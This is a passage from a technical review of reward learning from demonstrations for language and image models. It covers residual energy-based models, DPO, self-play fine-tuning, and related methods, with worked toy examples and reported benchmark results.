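The residual reward has the same ideal target as the full log-ratio reward and supervised fine-tuning, but it works better when the reward model is poor. Reward models often underestimate large ratios, and one that learned nothing would give every response the same score. The residual setup would then return the fine-tuned model, while the full setup would return the base model. If each reward came out at half its true size, the residual setup would give the three responses probabilities of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.28, which are much closer to the demonstrator's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 than the full setup's 0.43, 0.37 and 0.20.

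### Residual energy-based models of text

The idea is older than the current interest in rewards from demonstrations. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, gave the best-known version for language models, though they credit the same formula to work on speech and language from 2001, 2018 and 2019. An energy-based model gives each text a score without requiring the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Theirs has the form already described, a fixed language model reweighted by a learned score:

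P(y|x) ∝ P_LM(y|x) · exp( −E(x,y) )

Here −E serves as the residual reward. The language model had already been trained on the text the positives came from, so it corresponds to πSFT, not π0.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, the longer journal version, began by testing whether extensive likelihood training had left anything to correct. A classifier the size of the generator could tell real continuations from generated ones with 88% accuracy on news and 92% on fiction. The generator's own log-probability was nearly useless for the same task, at 51% and 57%, because the generator assigned real and generated continuations about the same likelihood.

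Deng and colleagues gave the language model 120 tokens of real text and had it write the next 40. They trained the scoring network by noise-contrastive estimation, with these continuations as the noise. To generate text, they drew 10,000 continuations from the language model, sampling each token from the ten most likely, and picked one continuation with probability proportional to exp(−E).

They measured the result with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. For the combined model this requires an estimate of the normalizing constant. On news text, with a 24-layer language model, the results were:

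| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 203 | 14.9 |
| Larger language model | 408 | 13.9 |
| Language model plus left-to-right scorer | 406 | 13.8 |
| Language model plus scorer reading in both directions | 406 | 12.4 |
| Language model plus scorer pretrained on outside text | 558 | 12.1 |

The fall from 14.9 to 12.4 is about 7 nats over a 40-token continuation, so after likelihood training the language model was still at least that far from real text in forward KL. A larger language model recovered less than 3 of the 7 nats. But the left-to-right scorer, similar in design to the language model, did hardly better than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters. Most of the gain came from letting the scorer read the whole continuation in both directions, which a model that writes one token at a time can't do.

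Human judges gave weaker support. On 56% of 333 news passages, more judges preferred the combined model's continuation than the larger language model's. Judges favored the real text over the best combined model's continuation on 55% of passages. Another check compared the average likelihood each model assigned to its own samples and to real text. The two averages differed by 21.6 for an earlier 12-layer language model and by 6.2 for the combined model.

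These were small models by present standards, but the limitations Deng and colleagues describe still apply. Resampling can only choose among continuations that the language model writes. If that model is weak, the classifier can lower its loss most easily by recognizing the model's blunders, and its score then removes the worst samples but does little to identify which of the others an expert would write. The method also needs thousands of samples to produce each continuation. Policy optimization would move that computation to training, but the policy would again be a left-to-right model and might not be able to represent everything the classifier had learned.

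### Three choices of positives and negatives

With a base model, a fine-tuned model and a set of demonstrations, there are three pairs to train a classifier on. Sun and van der Schaar compared all three. Assuming an ideal classifier and β = 1, each reward leads to these policies in the toy case:

| Classifier separates | Best policy, base reference | Best policy, fine-tuned reference |
|---|---|---|
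| Demonstrations from base samples | pD: 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | pD·πSFT/π0: 0.05, 0.54, 0.41 |
| Demonstrations from fine-tuned samples | pD·π0/πSFT: 0.52, 0.32, 0.16 | pD: 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned samples from base samples | πSFT: 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | πSFT²/π0: 0.11, 0.50, 0.39 |

The reward in the last row treats the fine-tuned model's own samples as the positives. Its ideal value, log πSFT − log π0, doesn't contain pD. Optimizing it with the base model as the reference reproduces the fine-tuned model, which the developer already has. If the reference is the fine-tuned model instead, optimization moves the policy past that model, further in the direction that fine-tuning moved the base model. Yang and colleagues use this extrapolation in distillation, with λ = 2 and the fine-tuned model as the teacher.

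Such a reward can still bring a policy closer to the demonstrator if fine-tuning stopped before the model matched it. In the toy case, β = 1.8 with the fine-tuned reference gives probabilities of about 0.19, 0.47 and 0.33, which is almost the demonstrator's distribution. But the right β can't be determined from the reward, and at β = 1 the policy has already moved past that distribution.

Sun and van der Schaar still recommend this reward because they worry that a classifier can succeed by detecting who wrote a text without learning how good it is. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, and their own models were much smaller. They expect the problem to be worst when the negatives come from the fine-tuned model, since that model has caught up in quality and the remaining differences are more likely to be stylistic. The base and fine-tuned models share an architecture and most of their training,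 so their samples should differ mainly because of the fine-tuning.

They tested this on prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of harmless and helpful dialogues. GPT-4 supplied 25,600 demonstrations for the harmless task, where its content filter blocked many others, and 42,700 for the helpful one. The model to improve was GPT-2 for the first task and Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma for the second. To compare rewards without the complications of reinforcement learning, they used best-of-N sampling: the fine-tuned model writes N responses, and the reward picks one. A separate public reward model, trained on human preferences, then scored the choice. On the harmless task its scores were:

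| Reward used to choose | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 | Win rate at N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations against base samples | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19% |
| Demonstrations against fine-tuned samples | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 17% |
| Fine-tuned against base samples | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 81% |
| log πSFT − log π0, computed directly | 1.93 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 84% |
| Human preference data | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 74% |

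The win rate is how often the chosen response scored higher than the response the fine-tuned model produces by taking the most likely token at each step. With more candidates, the win rate fell for the two demonstration-based rewards, so they were selecting for something that lowered the score. The reward from fine-tuned and base samples had a higher win rate than even the reward trained on human preferences.

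I don't think the harmless task shows why the scores fell, because even an accurate residual reward could have lowered them in this setup. The same scorer gave the GPT-4 demonstrations an average of 1.70 and the fine-tuned model 1.79, so a perfect imitator of GPT-4 would also have scored lower than the fine-tuned model. Best-of-N also has no penalty to keep it from moving past the demonstrator. With 50 candidates it can move up to 2.9 nats from the fine-tuned model, which exaggerates every difference between GPT-4 and the smaller model, including any that lower the score.

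The helpful task is better evidence for their explanation, because there the demonstrations did score higher than the fine-tuned model, and the classifier trained on fine-tuned and base samples again gave the best results. GPT-4 preferred the selected responses to the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones 93% of the time on this task and 68% of the time on the harmless task. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so its judgments partly measure how closely the responses resemble its own.

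The directly computed reward did slightly better than the classifier at every N, though the gaps were mostly within the error bars. The theory predicts this, because the classifier only estimates a quantity that the two models already provide. Sun and van der Schaar still favor the classifier when memory is short, since computing the ratio requires keeping both language models loaded.

### A residual reward for image generators

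Image generation offers a cleaner test because the same images can supply both the original training data and the positives. In discriminator-guided reinforcement learning, which Beltran-Velez and colleagues published in June 2026, the starting models had already trained on ImageNet (1.28 million labeled photographs), typically for more than a million steps, and the reward also comes from ImageNet. The method's "base model" is therefore closer to πSFT in the notation here, and its log-ratio reward is a residual reward with the matching reference.

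The procedure has two stages:

1. Generate images with the starting model. Pass them and real images through DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stay fixed, and train a linear classifier on the encoder's output to separate real from generated images of each class.
2. Take the classifier's logit as a fixed reward. Train the generator on its own samples for 3,000 steps, with a KL penalty to the starting model.

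The second stage uses adjoint matching, an algorithm that follows the gradient of the reward with respect to the image. Tokens are discrete, so the reward has no such gradient for text, and a language model would have to learn from the reward's value alone.

The usual measure of success is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of image features between generated and real images. Lower is better. With the reward and penalty equally weighted, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62 for SiT, one of four generators tested. For two others, it fell from 6.48 to 2.14 and from 7.16 to 3.72. For the fourth, it rose from 1.31 to 1.38. Across four sets of image features, equal weighting improved the score in 15 of 16 comparisons.

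These figures are for sampling without classifier-free guidance. In practice people use guidance, which pushes each image further toward its class label and already removes much of the gap. With the best guidance setting for each model, the gains were smaller, and FID for SiT got slightly worse.

Larger reward weights often worked better still. The distance to real images in DINOv2's feature space was lowest at λ between 5 and 10, although under the exact theory any λ other than 1 should miss the data distribution. Two departures from the theory could explain this. Training stopped after 3,000 steps, perhaps well short of the optimum. The runs with larger λ also penalized steep changes in the reward, which probably shrank the estimated log-ratios, so λ = 10 may not have applied ten times the true reward. Without that penalty, λ = 10 made the generator collapse onto a few high-reward images,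 as expected from the theory.

A million steps of ordinary training had not found the same improvement, so the researchers tested whether ordinary training could learn it at all. They used one of the improved generators as a teacher and trained a copy of the original generator on its images with the ordinary loss. The copy had the same architecture as the teacher, so it was capable of matching it. Over 900,000 steps, the copy saw about 52 million of the teacher's images, more than 150 times as many samples as reinforcement learning had used. It improved quickly at first, then leveled off well short of the teacher in all four feature spaces.

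This is good evidence that two methods with the same ideal target can produce different results, and that more data doesn't necessarily close the gap. It's less clear how far this applies to language models. These generators are ordinarily trained to predict the direction in which to move a partly noisy image, with a squared-error loss, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues argue that small errors in this prediction can ruin a face or a hand. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model minimizes the forward KL itself, so their explanation doesn't carry over directly.

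### Rewards restricted to chosen features

The classifier receives only the encoder's features for an image, so it can't estimate the full log-ratio. The best policy has the smallest KL divergence to the starting model among those whose features follow the data's feature distribution. This is the policy in Beltran-Velez and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier.

Let φ(y) be the features of a response y to some prompt, and let π^φ be the distribution of those features under a policy π. The ideal classifier score is log pD^φ − log πref^φ, evaluated at φ(y).

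First, reweighting the reference by the exponential of this score gives the features exactly the distribution pD^φ. Second, two responses with the same features get the same score, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. Third, the KL of any policy to the reference splits into two parts:

KL(π‖πref) = KL(π^φ‖πref^φ) + E[ KL( π(·|φ) ‖ πref(·|φ) ) ]

The first part is the same for every policy that matches the data's features. The second part measures how much a policy changes the relative probabilities of responses with the same features, and it is zero only if the policy leaves them unchanged. The reweighted policy does leave them unchanged, so no other policy matches the features with a smaller KL penalty.

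In the toy case, suppose the only feature is whether the response is A, and the reference is the base model. The best policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.53 and 0.27, as in the earlier example of a classifier that can't tell B from C. Its KL to the base model is 0.534. The demonstrator's distribution also satisfies the constraint, but its KL is 0.537 because it also changes the relative probabilities of B and C.

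The choice of features mattered more than the classifier built on them. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network made little difference. A classifier trained from scratch on raw images reached 95% accuracy but produced the worst generator of all those tested, another case where an accurate classifier gave a poor reward. Features from Inception-v3, a network trained only to classify objects, barely helped. For one generator, they lowered FID from 6.43 to 5.68, while DINOv2 features lowered it to 2.14, even though FID is computed from Inception features.

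Some of the improvement may come from DINOv2's outside knowledge rather than from the log-ratio, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect the encoder accounts for a large part of it.

For text, restricting the features directly addresses Sun and van der Schaar's worry about authorship. A developer who wants an expert's accuracy but not the expert's punctuation can give the classifier a measure of accuracy and hide the punctuation. This protection is incomplete because hidden traits can still change along with visible ones. If the reference model's correct answers tend to be long, increasing the share of correct answers will lengthen the average response, even if the expert's answers are short. The classifier will also fail to correct any real fault that its features don't capture.

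### Negatives from the current policy

All of these methods train the classifier once. As the policy improves, it starts to write responses that were rare or absent among the original negatives, and the reward for those responses is a guess. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* gives some idea of how much accuracy a classifier loses when the generator changes. A classifier trained against a convolutional generator was 93% accurate on that generator's text, but only 81% accurate on text from a transformer of similar quality. In another test, a classifier tuned on samples from the smallest GPT-2 model was 92% accurate on samples from the largest, compared with 99% for a classifier tuned on the largest model's own samples.

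The obvious remedy is to draw new negatives from the current policy and retrain the classifier. Let πk be the policy after k rounds. The ideal reward becomes the residual reward log pD − log πk, and the KL penalty must also be measured against πk. The objective is then still −KL(π‖pD), so the target is pD in every round. Arenz and Neumann (2020) used this kind of objective for imitation learning on simulated robots in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. Adversarial imitation treats the classifier and the policy as opponents in a game, which can make training unstable, and its convergence proofs cover only small policy updates. With the penalty and an exact reward, any increase in the objective reduces KL(π‖pD) by the same amount, so the updates don't have to be small.

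Without the KL penalty, training would need to take small steps. The average reward equals KL(π‖πk) − KL(π‖pD), so a policy can raise it just by moving away from πk. In the toy example, B has the highest residual reward when starting from the fine-tuned model, so the policy that maximizes reward always writes B. Its reverse KL to the demonstrator is 0.69, compared with 0.06 for the fine-tuned model. For a small step, KL(π‖πk) is negligible, so the problem hardly arises.

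Refreshing the negatives mainly corrects overrated responses. Suppose the first classifier overrates C by 1, so that the policy writes C 54% of the time instead of 30%. The next set of negatives then contains too many C's, and an accurate new classifier scores C exactly 1 lower than A and B, which corrects the error. The benefit is greater for rare responses. In the earlier example, a response that the demonstrator gives once in 10,000 times made up 69% of the policy's output. The original negatives might not have contained it. It appears about 6,900 times among 10,000 new negatives and about once among 10,000 demonstrations, a difference that any classifier is likely to detect.

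Jiaxiang Li and co-authors (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, reach refreshed negatives by another route. They look for the reward whose best policy, under a KL penalty to a fixed reference, makes the demonstrations most likely. Call that best policy πr. Since log πr = log πref + r/β − log Z, the gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters θ is

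(1/β) · ( E_pD[ ∇θ r(x,y) ] − E_πr[ ∇θ r(x,y) ] )

Each update raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on samples from the policy that the current reward produces. Training therefore has to alternate between improving the policy and updating the reward.

This objective is the supervised fine-tuning loss applied to a policy defined through a reward. If each response in the toy case has its own reward, starting at zero, with β = 1 and the base model as the reference, the first update changes the rewards of A, B and C in proportion to −0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same values as in the first fine-tuning gradient on the policy's logits. If the reward can take any form, the final policy is again pD.

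The approach does remove the difficulty of choosing β. A classifier's logit has a fixed scale, so using it with β = 0.5 gives the distorted policy of 0.03, 0.57 and 0.41 from the previous section. A reward trained by Li and co-authors' method scales with the penalty, converging to β·(log pD − log πref) up to a constant for each prompt. At β = 0.5 the reward is half the log-ratio, and the policy still matches the demonstrator. The reward also doesn't shrink as the policy improves, because it is measured against a fixed reference, unlike the reward from a classifier retrained against the latest policy.

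Each refresh of the classifier requires new samples and another round of training, and both research groups that used fixed classifiers avoided refreshing for that reason or because they feared instability. Refreshing is also better at reducing responses that the policy writes too often than at restoring those it has stopped writing. If the policy stops writing C, a new classifier will give C a very high score, because C appears among the demonstrations and never among the negatives. But policy optimization can't use that score until the policy happens to write C again.

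## Implicit log-ratio rewards in direct preference methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of the policy to its reference model. When DPO is trained on human preference labels, this reward reflects those preferences and differs from the log-ratio reward, despite the similar form. If demonstrations replace the preferred responses and base model samples replace the rejected ones, the two rewards are the same, and DPO at β = 1 becomes imitation.

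### From the best policy back to its reward

Taking logarithms of the closed form, as before, expresses a reward through its best policy:

r(x,y) = β·log( π∗(y|x)/πref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues use this equation to treat any policy π as a reward model. The implicit reward of π is r̂(x,y) = β·log( π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ), and π is the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty. They prove that every reward can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt.

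Z(x) is expensive to compute, but the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Substituting the implicit reward into that loss gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β·log( π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x) ) − β·log( π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here y⁺ is the response that people preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Each update raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x), with a weight of β·σ( r̂(x,y⁻) − r̂(x,y⁺) ). The weight is large when y⁻ has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks as the implicit reward of y⁺ rises above that of y⁻. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarization, dialogue and sentiment control.

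### Two different log-ratios

| | Log-ratio reward from demonstrations | Implicit reward in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | log pD − log π0 | β·(log π − log πref) |
| Source of information | Demonstrations | Human choices between responses |
| While the policy trains | Fixed | Changes with the policy |
| Best policy | pD, at β = 1 with reference π0 | πref·exp(r∗/β)/Z |

In the last row, r∗ is the reward that explains people's choices. Suppose that in the toy case r∗ is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so people prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. With the base model as the reference and β = 1, the ideal DPO policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. This result doesn't depend on the demonstrator's probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Raters with different preferences would produce a different policy from the same reference model.

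The log-ratio form is a way of writing the policy, and the preference labels determine which policy DPO learns, so the form doesn't make DPO a form of imitation.

### DPO with demonstrations as the preferred responses

Now let y⁺ come from the demonstrator and y⁻ from the base model, which is also the reference. As shown earlier, the pairwise loss is then lowest when the reward equals log pD − log π0, up to a constant for each prompt. Setting the implicit reward equal to this gives

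β·log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) = log( pD(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) + constant

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^(1−1/β) · pD(y|x)^(1/β)

Reinforcement learning with the log-ratio reward and KL weight β produces the same family of policies. At β = 1 the ideal solution is pD, and at smaller values it overshoots pD. DPO commonly uses β = 0.1. If one response has twice the ratio pD/π0 of another, the ideal policy at that setting multiplies the base model's odds of the first against the second by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while the demonstrator only doubles them.

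With real preferences, β sets how far the policy may move from the base model for a given reward, and developers can tune it freely. If they instead train on demonstration pairs to match the demonstrator, only one value of β is correct.

Small values of β can still work because training rarely reaches the ideal solution. The weight on a pair falls to about 1% of its maximum once the difference in implicit reward reaches 5. This takes a change of 5 nats in the log-probability gap between the two responses at β = 1, and 50 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β lets the policy move further before the gradient fades, but the learning rate and the number of epochs may stop it much sooner. If each prompt has a single demonstration that never appears among its negatives, the loss can keep falling at any β as the gap grows without limit.

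### Self-play fine-tuning

The best-known method of this kind is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It begins with a fine-tuned model, p₀, and repeats two steps:

1. The current model, pₜ, writes a response y′ to each prompt in the demonstration dataset.
2. Training produces the next model, pₜ₊₁, by minimizing the loss below, with pₜ as the reference.

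L_SPIN = E[ ℓ( β·log( π(y|x)/pₜ(y|x) ) − β·log( π(y′|x)/pₜ(y′|x) ) ) ]

Here y is the demonstration, and ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic loss, so each round is DPO on demonstration pairs. Chen and colleagues derived the method as a game between a classifier and a generator. The classifier scores demonstrations above the generator's responses, and the next generator maximizes that score under a KL penalty to pₜ. Restricting the classifier to scores of the form β·log(π/pₜ) makes the next generator equal to π, so one network serves as both classifier and generator.

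pD is a fixed point of SPIN for every β. If pₜ equals pD, then y and y′ have the same distribution, so the expected difference inside ℓ is zero for any new policy. Since ℓ is convex, the expected loss can't fall below ℓ(0), which the new policy attains when it equals pₜ. Chen and colleagues also prove that if pₜ differs from pD, there is some β for which keeping pₜ is not optimal.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds reach the fixed point. For the logistic loss, they show that a perfectly optimized round gives pₜ₊₁ ∝ pₜ·(pD/pₜ)^(1/β), which implies

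log( pₜ₊₁/pD ) = (1 − 1/β)·log( pₜ/pD ) + constant

Each round multiplies the remaining log-ratio by 1 − 1/β. The rounds converge only if β is above 0.5. Starting from the partly fine-tuned toy model, with A, B and C at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, exact optimization gives:

| KL weight | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.27, 0.45, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.48, 0.29 |
| β = 1 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
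| β = 0.5 | 0.10, 0.57, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00, 0.71, 0.29 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

At β = 0.5, the policy overshoots and then returns exactly to its starting point. At β = 0.1, the swings grow. This pattern fits Chen and colleagues' recommendation to use a larger β near convergence for stability. They trained for two epochs per round, so each round probably stopped well before its optimum.

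The SPIN experiments started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned with supervision on 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 of the same prompts raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later rounds less. On MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two more epochs of supervised fine-tuning added less than 1%. After one round of SPIN, the model roughly matched a version of Zephyr trained by DPO on 62,000 preference pairs, and it surpassed that version after the second.

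The paper describes the demonstrations as human data, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues. The experiment therefore shows a small model getting closer to a stronger one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed pD limits the performance the method can reach.

### When SPIN and supervised fine-tuning have the same gradient

Swamy and colleagues prove that one variant of SPIN is SFT with extra work. The variant uses the linear loss ℓ(m) = −m and draws its negatives from the policy at every step. Taking β = 1, the expected gradient of its loss is

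−E_pD[ ∇log π(y|x) ] + E_π[ ∇log π(y′|x) ]

The reference model has disappeared because it doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. The first term is the SFT gradient. The second is zero:

E_π[ ∇log π(y′|x) ] = Σ π(y′|x)·∇π(y′|x)/π(y′|x) = ∇ Σ π(y′|x) = ∇1 = 0

Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples has no effect on average, because the policy samples each response in proportion to its probability. Swamy and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response, which favors no response over another.

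In the toy case, suppose the policy is at the base model and has one logit per response. A negative sample of A changes the three logits by −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A negative sample of B changes them by 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and one of C by 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Weighting these changes by the probabilities of A, B and C (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) gives zero for every logit, so the negatives add noise to individual steps but don't change the average step.

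The result depends on sampling fresh negatives from the current policy. If the negatives keep coming from the base model, the linear loss moves the logits in proportion to pD − π0, or −0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, at every step. SFT's first step is the same, but its later steps shrink as the policy approaches the demonstrator. With stale negatives the steps never shrink, so the policy eventually writes B every time. Chen and colleagues rejected the linear loss for the related reason that its value has no lower bound.

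With the logistic loss, the expected SPIN gradient is still β/2 times the SFT gradient at the start of each round, because the policy equals the reference and every pair has a weight of β/2. Once the policy moves, the weight depends on both responses in a pair, so the negative term no longer averages to zero. Pairs that the policy already separates well get less weight, and pairs it ranks wrongly get more. SPIN's advantage over further SFT must therefore arise later in each round or come from differences in the training data and settings.

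### Scoring each response separately

The SPIN loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the demonstration and the negative response, so it can fall while the demonstration becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the demonstration probability 0.01 and the negative 0.1, and training at β = 1 lowers these to 0.005 and 0.0001. The demonstration's probability has halved, but its odds against the negative have risen 500-fold. The pair's gradient weight is therefore only about 0.002, too small to do much to restore the demonstration's probability. The lost probability has gone to responses that are neither demonstrations nor negatives.

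Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, observed such a decline in SPIN and proposed generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL). They start from the reverse-KL identity derived earlier, with the current model as the reference. Since Z(x) = 1 for the log-ratio reward, they don't need a pairwise loss to cancel it. They can put the implicit reward directly into the binary classifier's loss:

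L_GSIL = −E_pD[ log σ(f(x,y)) ] − E_πₜ[ log(1 − σ(f(x,y))) ], with f = β·log( π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x) ) + γ

Here πₜ is the model that generated the negatives, and γ adjusts the classifier's prior probability that a response is a demonstration. In the example above, with β = 1 and γ = 0, the demonstration keeps a weight of 0.67 however low the negative's probability falls, so training continues to raise the demonstration's probability.

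At β = 1 and γ = 0, the ideal policy is pD. Xiao, Li and colleagues introduce β as an exponent between 0 and 1 that trades bias against variance, and small values worked best in their tests. But a small β again changes the ideal policy. With γ = 0 and negatives drawn from the base model, β = 0.5 gives probabilities of about 0.05, 0.58 and 0.37 in the toy case, a slightly milder overshoot than DPO's 0.03, 0.57 and 0.41.

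They tested several classification losses on Zephyr, using only the preferred responses from the preference dataset UltraFeedback as demonstrations:

| Benchmark | SFT | SPIN | GSIL, logistic loss | GSIL, KLIEP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 40.35 | 53.98 | 55.43 | 56.11 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 28.13 | 28.63 | 31.84 | 30.71 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.82 | 31.70 | 36.58 | 35.97 |
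| MT-Bench | 6.25 | 6.47 | 6.89 | 6.84 |

Two more rounds with the logistic loss raised the programming score to 42.15 but lowered mathematics to 30.51. GPT-4 had rated the UltraFeedback responses, so using the preferred ones as demonstrations already introduces some preference information.

The KLIEP loss is −E_pD[f] + E_πₜ[exp(f)]. At β = 1 and γ = 0, the second term is the average of π/πₜ over samples from πₜ, which is always 1. The expected loss is then the SFT loss plus a constant for every policy, even with negatives from an older model. KLIEP nevertheless scored almost as well as the logistic loss. Its gains over SFT can't come from the density-ratio objective at those settings, so they must come from other settings, including a smaller β, or from training on a finite sample.

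Later work sought a more stable objective. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that SPIN becomes unstable when the model's response is identical to the demonstration. The difference inside the loss is then zero for every policy, so the pair provides no gradient. It also criticizes SPIN for training with a reward relative to the previous model when generation depends on the new model's probabilities alone. *SPACE* (2025) uses noise-contrastive estimation to separate the terms for real and generated responses, and proves convergence to the data distribution. It claims to be the first to apply noise-contrastive estimation to self-play fine-tuning, although GSIL's logistic loss at β = 1 and γ = 0 is already the standard binary form.

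### Preference training as density-ratio estimation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, apply the same reasoning to ordinary preference data. They treat the preferred responses as demonstrations from a distribution p_chosen and argue that RLHF implicitly imitates it. Their method, direct imitation learning (DIL), fits the ratio p_chosen/πref by writing it as π/πref. With its default loss, a least-squares one, DIL minimizes

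L_DIL = E[ −π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x) + ½·( π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x) )² ]

DPO follows from estimating the ratio with a contrastive loss that has one negative per preferred response. The calculation is the same as for demonstration pairs, so the ideal policy is p_chosen only at β = 1.

The argument also requires the rejected responses to be independent samples from the reference model. In real preference data they aren't, because people rejected them for being worse. Take the earlier raters, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and show them pairs of independent base samples:

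| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Preferred responses | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Rejected responses | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Ideal DPO policy, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

DPO moves the policy much further from A than imitating the preferred responses would. A policy that imitated them would still write A most of the time, because A appears in so many pairs and is often paired with itself. DIL would not reproduce p_chosen exactly here either. It estimates the ratio of preferred to rejected responses, and multiplying that ratio by the base model's probabilities gives values that sum to 1.29 instead of 1, so no policy can match them.

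Xiao, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the substitution, saying that rejected responses worked well in practice and that the aim was to make those responses less likely anyway. This is sensible, but it means that DIL also learns from what people disliked, so "imitation" describes only part of its objective.

The results support the concern about falling likelihoods. The likelihood of preferred responses declined less under DIL than under DPO. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the score of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model from 46.3 to 38.7, while DIL raised it to 49.0. For a Mistral-7B model, DPO lowered the score from 28.1 to 21.8 and DIL raised it to 32.2, although another preference method, KTO, reached 36.6.

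### Rewards from a cloned policy

The equation that gives DPO its implicit reward also works on a model that has only seen demonstrations. Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), used it to train simulated robots. They first clone the expert's behavior to get a policy q(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. The reward compares it with a prior p, which is uniform over actions:

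r̃(s,a) = α·( log q(a|s) − log p(a|s) )

The cloned policy is already optimal for this reward when p is the reference and the KL weight is α, a property the paper calls coherence. Training then continues with reinforcement learning at a lower KL weight, β < α.

For the reward to be useful, the cloned policy must fall back to the prior in states unlike the demonstrations, so that the reward there is zero. In demonstrated states, the reward is positive for the expert's actions and negative for others. Ordinary neural networks extrapolate too confidently, so Watson and colleagues designed a policy network that returns to the prior away from the data. In practice, they also used the cloned policy as the reference for the KL penalty, because using the uniform prior made the policy diverge during fine-tuning.

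In a small grid-like environment with several goals, the expert earned 0.266, the cloned policy 0.200 and the improved policy 0.257. In another, with a single goal and a forbidden state, cloning matched the expert until the researchers added a random disturbance. The cloned policy then earned 0.002, the improved policy 0.044 and the expert 0.052. The method also worked on a simulated hand with 27 dimensions of control. But on a difficult insertion task from camera images, cloning failed despite many demonstrations, and so did the reward from the cloned policy.

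Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, do something similar with language models. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, gives each token the reward

r̂(s,a) = log πSFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

Here, s is the prompt and the response so far, a is the next token, and π_half is a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. Training starts from πSFT. The policy generates responses, and each token's update uses the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response.

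They justify the reward by proving that token-level SFT optimizes the same objective as a special case of IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a value for each action. In this interpretation, log πSFT equals a token's true reward plus a change in future value, and these changes cancel over a whole response. However, the proof doesn't identify the expert's goals, because the same equation holds if log πSFT is itself the reward and future value is zero everywhere.

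The checkpoint prevents a bias toward short responses. Log-probabilities are never positive, so if log πSFT alone were the reward, each extra token would lower the total or leave it unchanged. The halfway checkpoint worked best. An early checkpoint made the rewards large and noisy, and a late one left little difference to reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues trained four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset. GPT-4o then compared each method's responses with the SFT model's on the AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives win rates in percent:

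| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Whole-response reward | Dense-Path | log πSFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3 | 59.2 | 46.6 | 61.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.6 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.6 |

The whole-response version credits every token with the total reward instead of the part that follows it. In exact policy-gradient theory, both versions have the same expected gradient, because a token can't affect the rewards before it. The 14-point gap on Mistral therefore suggests that training noise matters a great deal, although normalization and clipping may also affect the two versions differently.

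### Why reinforcement learning still changes the policy

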